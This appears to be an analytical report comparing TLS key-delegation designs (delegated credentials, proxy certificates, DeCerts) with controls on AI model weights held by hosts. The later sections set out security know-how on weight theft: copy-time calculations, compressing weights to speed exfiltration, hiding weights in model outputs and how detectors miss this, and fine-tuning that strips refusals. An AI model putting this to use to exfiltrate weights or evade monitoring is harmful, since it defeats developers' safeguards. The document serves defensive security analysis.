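Firefox is the only major browser that clearly supports delegated credentials. Cloudflare's documentation lists Firefox 77 as the first version with support, but Mozilla's *Enable TLS delegated credentials* shows that they were turned on in Firefox 89. Firefox 77 may have included the feature but left it switched off.

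In 2020 a developer asked on a public mailing list about support for delegated credentials in Chrome (Barkol, 2020, *Delegated Credentials on Chromium*). Adam Langley, who worked on BoringSSL, the encryption library that Chrome uses, replied that the library's support was mainly for servers. He said that adding support to the browser would probably require much larger changes to how Chrome checks certificates, and that there was no schedule for that. Chrome does not seem to have added it since. Cloudflare's documentation, updated in August 2026, still describes support as limited to very few clients and names only Firefox.

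Cloudflare offers delegated credentials to customers who use Keyless SSL, and Facebook built them into its own TLS software. An owner also needs a CA that will issue a certificate with the special extension. Cloudflare says only a handful of CAs do this, and that it has had success with DigiCert.

Very few sites had adopted them by early 2023, when Yoon and colleagues found just over 4,000 certificates with the extension. Only 29 of those were for domains among the 100,000 most popular. A certificate can have the extension without its owner ever having signed a credential, so actual use may have been lower still.

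Delegated credentials therefore supplement remote signing. They speed up visits from Firefox, but the owner still needs the key server for visitors using other browsers. Cloudflare's documentation lists TLS 1.3 as unsupported for Keyless SSL, although delegated credentials require TLS 1.3 or later. Perhaps the lack of support applies only to handshakes that the key server signs directly.

Firefox users cannot easily see that a site has delegated its identity. In Mozilla's developer discussion *Support Delegated Credentials for TLS Servers*, one person asked Mozilla to show the credentials to browser extensions, so that an extension could warn users when a site's key changed. A Mozilla developer replied that the warning was unlikely to be useful because the keys change often by design.

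### Why browsers did not adopt proxy certificates

Barnes and colleagues rejected proxy certificates. Browsers would have had to change their certificate-checking code, which is delicate and critical to security, whereas delegated credentials only affect the TLS software. Certificates can also carry many kinds of information, so an owner might sign a proxy certificate that conflicted with its own in ways nobody had planned for.

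Another objection to proxy certificates is that browsers build a chain from whatever certificates fit, and nothing in a proxy certificate ties it to a particular certificate above it. If an owner has two certificates with the same public key but different restrictions, somebody could attach the proxy certificate to the wrong one. A delegated credential avoids this because the owner's signature on it also covers the owner's whole certificate.

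The 2004 format was also a bad fit for the web because it bans the subject alternative name field, which Thompson and colleagues found Firefox uses to match a certificate to a site. Chuat and colleagues lifted the ban in their version, but browser makers would have had to adopt a new format. By November 2019, Mozilla, Cloudflare and Facebook had all announced plans to support delegated credentials, so proxy certificates had no obvious sponsor.

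These objections don't fully explain the outcome, because most browsers still don't support delegated credentials, which answered the objections. Chuat and colleagues point out that a connection that depends on either method may fail if the browser doesn't support it. Site owners therefore have little reason to adopt a method until most browsers support it, and browser makers have little reason to add it while few sites use it.

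### Designs that rely on CAs or the domain name system

In principle, a CA could give the owner a limited CA certificate, using the name constraints field to restrict it to example.com and its subdomains. The owner could then issue ordinary certificates to its hosts. Browsers would not need a new kind of credential, but they would have to enforce the restriction. Chuat and colleagues cite the 2014 finding by Liang and colleagues that Firefox was the only major browser that checked name constraints. They add that a gap in the standard could let a dishonest holder issue certificates for any domain undetected. CAs did not offer these limited CA certificates to owners at the time.

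Another option is for the CA to keep issuing the certificates but make them expire quickly. Under RFC 9115, a standard for short-term, automatically renewed certificates, the CDN generates a key pair and sends a certificate request to the owner, who forwards it to the CA. The CDN then fetches renewed certificates from a server it does not control. If the owner stops the renewals, the CDN's last certificate soon expires.

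Browsers can treat these short-lived certificates as ordinary ones, a big advantage over proxy certificates and delegated credentials. Thompson and colleagues object that the certificates lack fine control over subdomains, though an owner should be able to forward only requests for the names it wants to delegate. The dependence on the CA is harder to avoid. Barnes and colleagues note that a shorter certificate life leaves less time for renewal, so an outage at the CA is more likely to take the site down.

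Yoon and colleagues made delegated credentials cancellable. Each credential gets a serial number. To cancel a credential, the owner creates a subdomain named after that number, and the browser looks for the subdomain during the handshake. Digital signatures on the domain's records stop an attacker from forging the answer. Because the owner can cancel a credential at any time, it can be valid for much longer than seven days, and the owner does not need a server to keep issuing new ones.

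They built this into a test version of Firefox and connected from Seoul to servers in Seoul, Virginia and Paris. The extra lookup added about 130 milliseconds to a connection, or 50 if a nearby server had already stored the answer. The design assumes that no attacker controls the servers that publish the domain's records. But some owners let their CDN run those servers. An owner who no longer trusted its CDN might have to move its records elsewhere before it could reliably cancel the delegation.

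### Delegation Certificates

Thompson and colleagues returned to full certificates in 2025 with a proposal they call Delegation Certificates, or DeCerts. They set four goals. The owner should be able to:

- delegate explicitly to a named CDN for particular domains
- withdraw the delegation promptly
- limit what the CDN may do and make those limits clear to it
- let the browser see who has delegated what to whom.

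A DeCert works much like a proxy certificate. The CDN sends the owner a public key, and the owner signs a certificate for it. The certificate names the CDN as its holder, and a new extension lists the subdomains that the certificate covers and those it excludes. For example, an owner could use one certificate to delegate *.example.com except login.example.com. With a proxy certificate or an ordinary one, the owner would normally have to list every subdomain it wanted to delegate and get a new certificate whenever it added one.

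The owner can also set a path length. If it is 1, the CDN can sign a DeCert for a partner, but only for names within the CDN's own grant, and the partner can't delegate further. Long chains of short-lived certificates are hard to maintain because each certificate depends on the ones above it. If the top one lasts only a few hours, everyone below may need new certificates just as often. Thompson and colleagues propose renewing the upper certificates with the same keys, so that those below remain valid.

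To test the idea, the researchers changed 17 files in Firefox, adding 114 lines of code, and set up a local website with their own CA. An unmodified Firefox refused to connect, with an error the user could not bypass, because the new extension is marked as one that browsers must understand. The modified version accepted a certificate for every subdomain of a.localhost except b.a.localhost. For b.a.localhost, it showed a warning that the user could bypass. The modified version showed the user nothing unusual when it accepted a DeCert, so the fourth goal covers what the browser can find out, not necessarily what visitors see.

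The prototype shows that the change to one browser could be small, but not that browser makers would accept it. DeCerts also require changes to the certificate-checking code that Barnes and colleagues wanted to leave alone.

Any existing website certificate could sign a DeCert. Thompson and colleagues count this as an advantage because CAs, which might lose business, could not refuse to take part. But it also removes the protection that Sullivan and Ladd wanted from the DelegationUsage extension. If browsers began to accept DeCerts, a thief with brief access to any owner's key could sign one that lasted as long as the owner's certificate, even if the owner never planned to delegate.

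None of these limits would stop a careless CDN from serving the wrong content under a name it is allowed to use. Shobiri and colleagues, cited by Thompson and colleagues, examined 14 CDNs and found weaknesses in how all of them checked the identity of the owner's server. Liang and colleagues found similar weaknesses. DeCerts are not designed to address this problem.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What the host holds | What the owner can limit | How the permission ends | What has to change |
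|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sharing | The site's private key | Nothing that browsers check | The certificate expires or the CA cancels it | Nothing |
| Remote signing | No private key for the site | Each full handshake | The owner stops signing | The owner runs a key server |
| Proxy certificates (2020 web version) | Its own key and a certificate from the owner | Names, time, further delegation, other policies | The owner stops renewing | Browsers |
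| Delegated credentials | Its own key and a credential from the owner | Time | The credential expires within seven days | Browsers, and the owner's certificate needs an extension |
| Name-constrained certificates | Its own key and a certificate from the owner | Names, time | The certificate expires or the owner cancels it | CAs must offer them and browsers must enforce the limits |
| Short-term renewed certificates | Its own key and a certificate from a CA | Names, time | The owner stops the renewals | CAs must support the process |
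| Revocable delegated credentials | Its own key and a credential from the owner | Time | The owner adds a subdomain, or the credential expires | Browsers, and the domain needs signed records |
| DeCerts | Its own key and a certificate from the owner | Names and exceptions, time, further delegation | The owner stops renewing or cancels | Browsers |

Chuat and colleagues compared a larger set of 19 schemes, including several for cancelling certificates, against 19 possible benefits. They cared most about whether an owner could end a certificate's validity without involving a CA, and delegate some or all of its rights without involving a CA or sharing a key. They concluded that short-lived proxy certificates and delegated credentials offered most of the benefits. Delegated credentials got only partial credit for letting owners set policies, because an owner can choose only the validity period.

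Thompson and colleagues were less favourable to proxy certificates. They agree that owners can issue the certificates without a CA's help and control further delegation, but say that the certificates do not allow efficient control over subdomains or tell the browser who the host is. Chuat and colleagues, by contrast, present separate control of each subdomain as one of the main advantages.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two papers rated different things. Thompson and colleagues assessed the 2004 format, which bans the subject alternative name field, while Chuat and colleagues assessed their own 2020 revision. Thompson and colleagues also wanted an owner to be able to exclude a few subdomains from a broad grant, not just to issue a certificate for each subdomain. The 2020 revision might allow this through its name constraints field, but Chuat and colleagues give no example.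 AbdelRahman Abdou co-wrote both papers, so the difference probably doesn't reflect a dispute between rival groups.

Thompson and colleagues, however, rate proxy certificates more generously than Chuat and colleagues do on ending a delegation. They give full credit because they assume the certificates will have short lifetimes, while Chuat and colleagues give only partial credit because nothing forces an owner to keep those lifetimes short. Thompson and colleagues are also inconsistent about name-constrained certificates, which fail on subdomain control in their text but pass in their summary table.

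### Connections that outlive the permission

All the designs that rely on expiry depend on browsers noticing when a credential runs out. Chuat and colleagues point out that a browser already connected to the host may not notice. A TLS connection usually closes after a few minutes without use, but a busy one can stay open indefinitely, and the browser does not normally check the certificate again while it is open.

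Session resumption can extend the gap much further. After a full handshake, the server can give the browser a secret that lets it reconnect later with a shorter exchange. The secret can last up to seven days, and when the browser uses it, the server usually supplies a new one with its own seven-day limit. Suppose a CDN's credential expires on Friday and a visitor connects on Thursday. The visitor's browser could resume the session the following Wednesday, receive a new secret, and resume again the week after. If the browser never rechecks the credential, this could continue for as long as the visitor returns at least once a week.

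Remote signing has the same weakness. Cloudflare contacts the owner's key server only when a browser starts a new session, so switching off the key server would not by itself end the old ones. The redesigned version of Keyless SSL, which has a security proof, forbids resuming sessions except in special cases.

Chuat and colleagues wrote in 2020 that browsers did not check whether a certificate was still valid when they resumed a session. That is no longer true of all browsers, if it ever was. The code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, verifies the server's certificate even on resumed sessions. It uses a setting that *Option to reverify certs on resumption* added to the BoringSSL library. The setting is off by default, so other software that uses the library has to turn it on. According to a comment in QUICHE, Google's code for a newer network protocol, theage of the session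 matters because the certificate may have expired, or browsers may have stopped trusting it, since the first check. Go's *crypto/tls*, a widely used library for servers and other programs, has also added a basic check.

These changes concern ordinary certificates. Barnes and colleagues recommend, but do not require, that a browser which rechecks a certificate when resuming a session also recheck the delegated credential. Whether browsers do this matters most for Firefox, since it accepts delegated credentials, but Firefox's behavior can't be inferred from the Chromium code.

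The simplest solution is to turn resumption off, as Tor Browser does to stop sites from tracking people, but this slows connections. Chuat and colleagues would rather let the owner set the rule for each subdomain in a proxy certificate, so that the owner could forbid resumption on a login page and allow it on other pages. A browser could also refuse to use a resumption secret after the host's credential expires, but if credentials last only minutes, this would make resumption almost useless.

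A former host can exploit the gap only with visitors who connected while its permission was valid, because new visitors would see that the credential had expired. It would also have to intercept the earlier visitors' connections to the real site, as it would with a leftover key.

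## Which limits on a delegated key also work for weights

The limits in the certificate designs work because browsers enforce them. After a credential expires, the host still has its private key, but browsers reject connections to the host and to any thief with a copy of the key.

Nobody has to accept a copy of a model's weights for it to run. A developer could write an expiry date into the file, but it would work only if the software loading the weights checked it, and the holder can use other software.

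Web users and users of a stolen model also have different interests. Thompson and colleagues assume that the browser is trustworthy and that the CDN may be malicious or careless. That makes sense for the web, because someone trying to reach their bank is better off if the browser refuses to connect to an impostor. But someone using a stolen model, who may be the thief, is getting what they wanted and has no reason to run software that would stop them.

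A limit on a key therefore works for weights only if something other than the host can enforce it. The candidates are the developer's servers, special hardware inside the host's machines, the network around those machines, contracts and the law. Contracts and the law can deter a host but can't stop a copy from running.

### Keeping the secret at home

With remote signing, the owner's key server enforces the limit, because the CDN can't complete a new handshake without a signature from that server. The same limit works for weights if the developer runs the model on its own servers and the host forwards requests to them. The host never receives the weights, and the developer can refuse any request.

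Keeping the secret on the owner's own servers is a much greater burden for a model than for a website. A website's key server produces one signature at the start of a visit, and the CDN does the rest of the work. A model uses its weights for every token, so a developer that keeps them on its own servers does nearly all the computing, and the host is only a reseller. This arrangement also doesn't work for a customer that wants the model to run in its own building.

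A split closer to remote signing may be possible. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small model draft an answer, ask a larger model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and then revise the draft. They suggest that a powerful model could sit behind a very low-bandwidth connection while a weaker one interacts with users. A host might then run the weaker model while the developer keeps the powerful one.

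The researchers looked at problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one had got right. After the ten answers, the small model solved 23% to 72% of these on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But on the easier tests it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, and in the main experiments the large model could see the correct solution. The ten answers therefore fall far short of giving the host's customers the large model.

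### A separate secret for each host

Proxy certificates and delegated credentials let each CDN use its own key pair. If one CDN's key leaks, the other CDNs' keys are unaffected, because browsers accept each credential only with the key it names.

Two hosts that run the same model have the same weights, so a thief needs to steal from only one of them. The developer can't make the stolen copy useless by giving the other host a new one. The model is therefore only as safe as the least careful host keeps it.

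While the weights are encrypted, the developer can keep the hosts separate by using a different key for each host's copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies with one key. With separate keys, a leaked key opens only one host's copy, but that copy still contains the whole model.

The developer could also mark each copy. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model, which is enough to record when and where a copy was in use. They could still read the message after training the model further, but they did not test whether somebody could deliberately remove it. The mark could show which host had lost a copy, and might help the developer in court. It would not prevent anyone from running the copy, so this limit only partly works for weights.

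### Narrow scope

An owner narrows a CDN's right by listing fewer names. Browsers then reject the CDN for all other names, while the listed ones work as well as before. A developer might similarly want to give a host that serves hospitals a model that can help with medicine but not with cyberattacks. But a model's abilities are not separate the way names are, so the developer can't simply remove one and leave the rest unchanged.

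Developers usually restrict a model by training it to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further to remove the refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with published weights. For every model, at least one kind made it far more willing to answer harmful requests while lowering its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Five of the 21 were versions of Meta's Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences, some designed to resist tampering. All 21 were small by current standards, with no more than about 8 billion weights.

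Deleting the ability from the model might be safer. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested this with harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, such as programming in Perl. In all five attempts, editing a single layer of an 8-billion-weight model removed about half of its ability to write working Perl without much damage to its ability in two other programming languages. Training on eight examples then restored at least half of what each edited model had lost. Edits to more layers mostly damaged the other languages or left the model producing cut-off answers.

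Proud and Fram also trained a model to refuse geography questions. It refused all 159 test questions, but when they asked it to judge suggested answers with a yes or no, it picked the right answer in 91% of the cases where the suggestions included it. The much weaker model that supplied the suggestions was right about as often by itself, which makes this result less striking. Still, no method they tried removed one ability, spared the related ones and also survived retraining.

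A developer could instead plan for removal before training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that directs knowledge of one subject into a reserved set of weights, which the developer can later erase. The experiments included removing biology from one model and one of two languages from another. If this worked for frontier models, a developer could perhaps erase different subjects for different hosts, so that each host's model would lack the knowledge rather than have instructions not to use it.

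However, that would be a different product, and so would a smaller model. Customers of a smaller model get worse answers to all sorts of questions, whereas visitors to www.example.com don't notice that the CDN isn't authorized to serve admin.example.com.

The developer can partly limit the scope of the service, though not of the weights themselves. If the hardware lets only approved software read the weights, the developer can build safeguards into that software, and the host can't serve the model without those safeguards. A contract can also set which customers the host may accept.

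### Expiry

Chuat and colleagues describe each renewal of a proxy certificate as extending the CDN's lease. A developer can lease weights similarly by giving the host an encrypted copy and releasing the decryption key, for a limited time, only to machines whose hardware confirms that they are running approved software. After the lease expires, the host still has the encrypted copy but can't load the model again.

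Refusing a host the next key doesn't stop a model that is already running, because a machine that has decrypted the weights doesn't need the key again until it restarts. Session resumption leaves the same gap on the web, where a browser that checked the host's credential on the first visit may not check it on later ones. For a lease to end on time, the approved software itself has to stop the model and erase the decrypted weights in memory, using a clock that the host can't turn back.

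If a readable copy of the weights gets out of that software, the problem is worse than a resumed session. The former CDN can exploit one only if its old visitors return, and browser makers can prevent this with an update, but no update can reach a copy of the weights on somebody else's machine.

A lease is therefore most useful if it ends before a thief can finish copying the weights. The copying time is

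t = N × b / r,

where N is the number of weights, b is the number of bits used to store each one, and r is the number of bits per second that the thief can send out.

Suppose a model has one trillion weights stored at one byte (8 bits) each, or 1 TB. If a thief can send 10 Gbit/s, copying the model takes 8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 10 Mbit/s, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. A seven-day lease makes no difference at the faster speed, but at the slower speed the thief has only 756 GB, about three-quarters of the model, when the lease ends.

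This assumes that the thief:

- can read the weights on the leased machine, but only until the lease ends
- starts on the first day and uses the whole connection
- needs a complete copy
- has no other way to get the weights out.

It also assumes that the developer does not renew the lease. If renewal is automatic, the thief finishes in the second week, so the lease helps only if somebody notices the theft within the first seven days and refuses to renew.

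### Limiting what leaves the data centre

In this example, the slow connection does more to protect the weights than the lease does. Rinberg and colleagues justify such egress limits by pointing out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB through its network, whatever method they used. Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even a thief who had broken into much of the system would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected.

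A limit of 10 Mbit/s could be practical for a service that sends only text. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. At 10 Mbit/s, a data centre could send 864 billion bits a day, enough for 3.6 million such users if they spread their requests evenly. If each user also received an image and half an hour of speech a day, the data centre could serve only about 3,600. People who keep AI agents working all day would need far more than ten pages.

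Compression helps the thief. Companies normally compress models in ways that keep them fast to run, but a thief can accept a copy that needs repair. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight and then retrained it on a small fraction of the original amount of data. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. If the same method worked on the trillion-weight model, the copying times would be:

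| Bits per weight | Size of the copy | Time at 10 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 18.5 days |
| 8 | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 9.3 days |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 2 minutes | 1.3 days |

A seven-day lease would no longer prevent the theft at 10 Mbit/s. The limit would have to be below about 1.9 Mbit/s.

The last row is a guess about a model hundreds of times larger than the one in the experiment. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, and suggest that compressing 16-bit weights by 100 times or more may be possible. For the largest model, though, they measured only how close the compressed weights were to the originals, not how well the model worked afterwards. Rinberg and colleagues point out that defenders can use compression too. Text generally compresses better than weights, so a developer could compress the model's answers and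 lower the limit.

A thief could also hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes rerunning requests on a trusted server and looking for differences. It estimates that, for a 1 TB model sending out 1,000 GB a day, this would increase the time needed to secretly leak the weights from about a day to more than 200 days.

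That estimate now looks optimistic in practice. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that a simple alarm based on the earlier method missed every attack of one kind and went off on nearly all normal traffic. Their own method avoided false alarms in the tests but missed some slow leaks. They conclude that a developer can monitor and slow this channel but can't close it, because a model has to send answers to its users.

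An egress limit also does little to protect the decryption key, which is small enough to send out in a single message. A thief who already has the encrypted weights, perhaps from a less secure storage system, needs only that key to decrypt them.

Finally, the host usually runs the network. Its egress limit can protect the weights from outside intruders, but not from the host or from an employee who walks out with a disk. Brown and colleagues do not model physical theft. A developer that doesn't trust its host has to rely on the hardware to keep the weights unreadable, so expiry only partly works for weights.

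### Path length

If an owner sets a path length of 0, browsers reject any partner to which the CDN tries to pass on its right. A similar limit would not stop a host that can read a model's weights from sending them to a partner, because the partner can run them without showing anyone a chain of certificates.

Encrypting the weights gives the developer some control over who can use them. The developer's key server can release the decryption key only to machines on a list, so a partner that receives the encrypted file can't use it unless the developer adds the partner's machines to the list.

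The list protects the developer only if the host can't change it. The most convenient place for the key server is often the cloud provider's own key service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. That would be like letting a CDN decide whether browsers should accept its credentials.

A limit on reselling access works in part for weights. A host can resell access to the model without moving the weights, and hardware can't easily detect whether a customer is passing answers on to somebody else. The developer therefore has to rely on a contract and on monitoring how customers use the model.

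### Revocation

On the web, the CA revokes a certificate and browsers are supposed to check for this, but many don't. Revocation is simpler in one respect for a developer with a key server, because the developer only has to update that server. Once the server refuses a host's requests, the host can't load the model again.

The developer also has to revoke its approval of old software versions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing a version's access to the decryption key when the developer retires that version, especially if it has a known security flaw. Otherwise the old version would be much like a stale certificate, and an attacker could start it, obtain the key in the normal way and use the flaw to reach the weights.

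Revocation works partly for weights. It can stop machines that still have to ask for the decryption key, but it doesn't affect a copy that somebody can already read. A court can order a former host to delete such a copy, but it may be hard to confirm the deletion. Even an encrypted copy carries some risk, because a thief can keep it until the key leaks or somebody breaks the encryption.

### Visibility to users

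Even on the web, visitors can't easily see that a site has delegated its identity. A developer can provide some visibility without special hardware by publishing a list of its authorised hosts. Where a host has such hardware, customers could also use its signed report to check what software the host was running. Honest customers may want to check who handles their data and whether they are getting the model they paid for. People looking for a stolen copy, or one without safeguards, won't be put off by a host's absence from the list. Visibility therefore works only partly for weights, by protecting customers.

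### The results of the test

| Limit | Enforcer on the web | Candidate enforcer for weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the secret at home | The owner's key server | The developer's own servers | Transfers, but the developer has to run the model |
| A separate secret for each host | Browsers | A key server for encrypted copies; courts, with the help of hidden marks | In part: every readable copy is the same |
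| Narrow scope, in the weights | Browsers | None once the host can read and retrain them | Fails |
| Narrow scope, in the service | Browsers | Hardware that runs only approved software; contract | In part |
| Expiry | Browsers | Hardware and a key server; egress limits slow copying | In part: a readable copy outlives the lease |
| Path length | Browsers | A key server that the developer controls; contract for resale | In part |
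| Revocation | CAs and browsers | A key server; courts | In part: it stops only future loading |
| Visibility to users | Browsers, if they show it | A public list of hosts; signed hardware reports | In part: it helps only honest customers |

Several of these verdicts depend on the same hardware, so a single flaw in it could defeat several limits at once. The host also has physical access to this hardware, which sits in its own building, whereas browsers run on visitors' devices, out of the host's reach. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include physical attacks on a machine's memory among the risks. They also quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose stated aim is to make attacks on such hardware uneconomic or impractical, which is weaker than making them impossible.

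### Is the comparison too weak to guide policy?

A critic could reasonably say that the comparison fails at the most important point, because browsers enforce nearly every limit on a delegated key and weights have no equivalent enforcer. A developer could also work out from ordinary security thinking, without knowing about certificates, that somebody other than the host must enforce a limit.

The critic is right that the web's record can't show how likely a host is to steal a model. A CDN has little to gain from impersonating one of its own customers, but a cloud company that builds competing models could gain a lot from a rival's weights. The risk estimates behind a hosting policy need to be based on direct evidence about hosts, hardware and thefts of weights.

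The comparison is more useful for finding mistakes in a proposed arrangement. If a seven-day licence exists only in a contract, the model still runs on the eighth day, whereas a seven-day credential would no longer be accepted. The web also has failures that a developer might not anticipate, such as permissions that nobody cancels after a customer leaves and sessions that continue after a credential expires. Both have close counterparts when weights are leased.

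### Trade secrets, films and hardware security modules

Trade secret law may be a better model for deliberate theft by a known company. It protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and weights seem closer to that than to a certificate. Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, that executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give a corporate espionage team physical access to the machines that run Anthropic's models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that this would almost certainly be a felony, perhaps under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, and could send executives to prison. He thought the possible damage to a company such as Microsoft far outweighed any gain.

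Habryka answered that executives sometimes commit crimes under pressure, and gave Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as an example. He guessed there was a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. An Anthropic employee also thought such a theft unlikely, and said the company's security policy did not cover it at that stage.

Hodak's argument is fairly persuasive about large companies with a lot to lose, so the law may restrain the big cloud providers more than the table implies. It is much less persuasive about a criminal group or a foreign government that breaks into a host. A lawsuit also can't make the weights secret again once somebody has published them.

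Film distribution is closer in its technical details. Cinemas receive digital films as encrypted files, with separate keys that work only on particular equipment and between set dates. Distributors also hide marks in the picture and sound to trace a pirated recording to the cinema it came from. As with weights, the value is in the content itself, and the equipment has to decrypt it to use it.

When a film leaks, the studio loses ticket sales, mostly in the first weeks, while a leaked model may help people do harm for as long as it remains useful. The film comparison may still be the better one for a developer worried mainly about competitors. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues note that a leak that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. But film distribution offers little guidance on the safeguards that a model's host has to run, because a cinema does not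 have to screen audience members' requests or report suspicious ones.

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and signs with it without revealing it. Chuat and colleagues suggest that a website owner could keep its main key in one. A model developer wants a similar device for its weights, one that lets the host run the model without giving it access to them.

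Weights are harder to protect this way because far more work has to happen inside the protected hardware. A common type of private key is 256 bits long, and the device uses it for one short calculation at a time. The model in the example has 8 trillion bits of weights, and inference needs all of them in readable form. The protected hardware therefore has to include large AI chips, probably many, and the connections between them. Confidential computing tries to provide this, but far more hardware and software has to work correctly than in a device that holds a key.

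A hardware security module also doesn't check whether a request is legitimate. Someone with permission to use it can have it sign a credential for an impostor without the key ever leaving the device. Similarly, a host could keep a developer's weights secret and still serve the model to people who should not have access to it.

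## Choosing who runs the model and where the weights sit

A developer settles many of these questions when it chooses how customers will reach its model. It can keep the model on its own servers and let another company sell access. It can rent machines from a cloud provider and run the model there itself, or let the cloud provider run it. It can also install the model in a customer's building, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

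| Arrangement | Who stores the weights | Who could read them | Who sees prompts | Who runs safeguards | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding through a reseller | The developer | The developer | The developer, and the reseller if its gateway decrypts them | The developer | The developer or the reseller |
| Developer-run service on rented machines | The developer, on the cloud's machines | The developer, and the cloud unless hardware prevents it | The developer | The developer | The developer or the cloud |
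| Cloud-run service | The cloud | The cloud, unless hardware prevents it | The cloud, if its own rules allow | Mostly the cloud | The cloud |
| Installation on a customer's premises | The customer, on a locked-down machine | The customer, unless hardware prevents it | The customer | Mostly the customer | The customer, and the developer if the machine has to stay in contact |
| Published weights | Anyone | Anyone | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, for all copies at once |

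Forwarding is the counterpart of Keyless SSL, because the host must contact the developer's servers. In every other arrangement, the weights sit on machines that the developer doesn't own.

### Who operates the service behind a cloud's brand

AWS, Microsoft and Google all sell Anthropic's Claude models. The name on the invoice often doesn't show who runs them:

| Service | Who runs the model | Whose machines | Arrangement |
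|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's, some of them probably rented | Forwarding |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's | Cloud-run |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic's, some of them probably rented | Forwarding |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft's | Developer-run |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic | Google's | Developer-run |
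| Claude on Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google's | Cloud-run |

The two AWS services are easy to confuse, and AWS (2026) launched the Claude Fable 5.1 model on both. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes the service of the same name as a commercial integration for billing and access. AWS checks the customer's identity and sends the bill, while Anthropic processes the prompts outside AWS and may route them to its "primary cloud". In its comparison of the two services, AWS calls Claude Platform a third-party offering and warns that AWS compliance programmes and audit reports do not cover it.

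The phrase "primary cloud" suggests that Anthropic itself rents machines for its service. Forwarding therefore means that the reseller doesn't add another copy of the weights, but an outside company may still store them.

Anthropic runs Claude in Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, whether the customer picks the option hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, or the one on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure. The more capable Fable and Mythos models are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Foundry also includes models that Microsoft hosts itself as the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf, so customers can't assume that every Foundry model is run the same way.

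Google gives its two versions clearer names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google sets the Google-managed version's usage limits, controls its data handling and decides when to retire each model, which may not be when Anthropic does. Anthropic is in charge of the other version, though its *Claude on Google Cloud* indicates that the model still runs on Google's machines.

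Google's Gemini models compete with Claude, yet Anthropic lets Google run some of its most capable models in the Google-managed service, which includes Fable 5.1 and, for a limited set of customers, Mythos 5.1. In Foundry, Anthropic keeps the same model families off Azure. Technical or commercial reasons may explain this difference better than any judgement about which company is more trustworthy.

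### What the cloud controls when it runs the model

In 2026 OpenAI began selling its frontier models through Amazon Bedrock as well as through Microsoft. InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reported that the launch came a month after OpenAI revised its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft. Amazon (2026) announced a limited preview of OpenAI's models on 28 April and the full release of GPT-6 Astra on 8 September. Amazon also lists the French developer Mistral among Bedrock's suppliers. AWS runs Bedrock, so OpenAI and Mistral have the same kind of arrangement there as Anthropic.

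The developers have not all agreed to the same monitoring, however. Anthropic requires human review for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. As of October 2026, AWS's data retention documentation says that AWS keeps prompts and outputs for these models for up to 30 days and that AWS staff may read them. An older setting gave AWS permission to share this material with the developer, but AWS now says that it doesn't share any. Amazon says that GPT-6 Astra doesn't require customers to share data with OpenAI either. It also says that two OpenAI services for cybersecurity work are designed so that nobody can see customers' prompts or outputs. One of these services provides a model trained specifically for cybersecurity and is available only to eligible customers.

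Bedrock may also automatically check for use that breaks AWS's rules or the developer's, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. These checks could catch some misuse without a person reading anything. But a developer that wants its own staff to investigate a suspicious customer is in a weaker position on Bedrock than in Foundry, where Anthropic reviews what its safety systems flag.

The weights on Bedrock are harder to classify. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes the newer software that serves Bedrock's models. AWS left out the usual tools for logging in to the machines, so its staff cannot sign in and look at customers' data. That should also make it harder for them to copy weights. But AWS makes the promise about customers' data and also designed the system that enforces it, so the developer is still trusting AWS as a company, even if it no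 longer has to trust every AWS engineer.

When a cloud provider runs the service, the developer also depends on that provider to switch the model off. Developers can't access the AWS accounts where Bedrock keeps their models, so they presumably have to ask AWS to withdraw a model. In an emergency, the provider's agreed response time could matter more than the developer's legal right to stop the service.

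### The Slack arrangement

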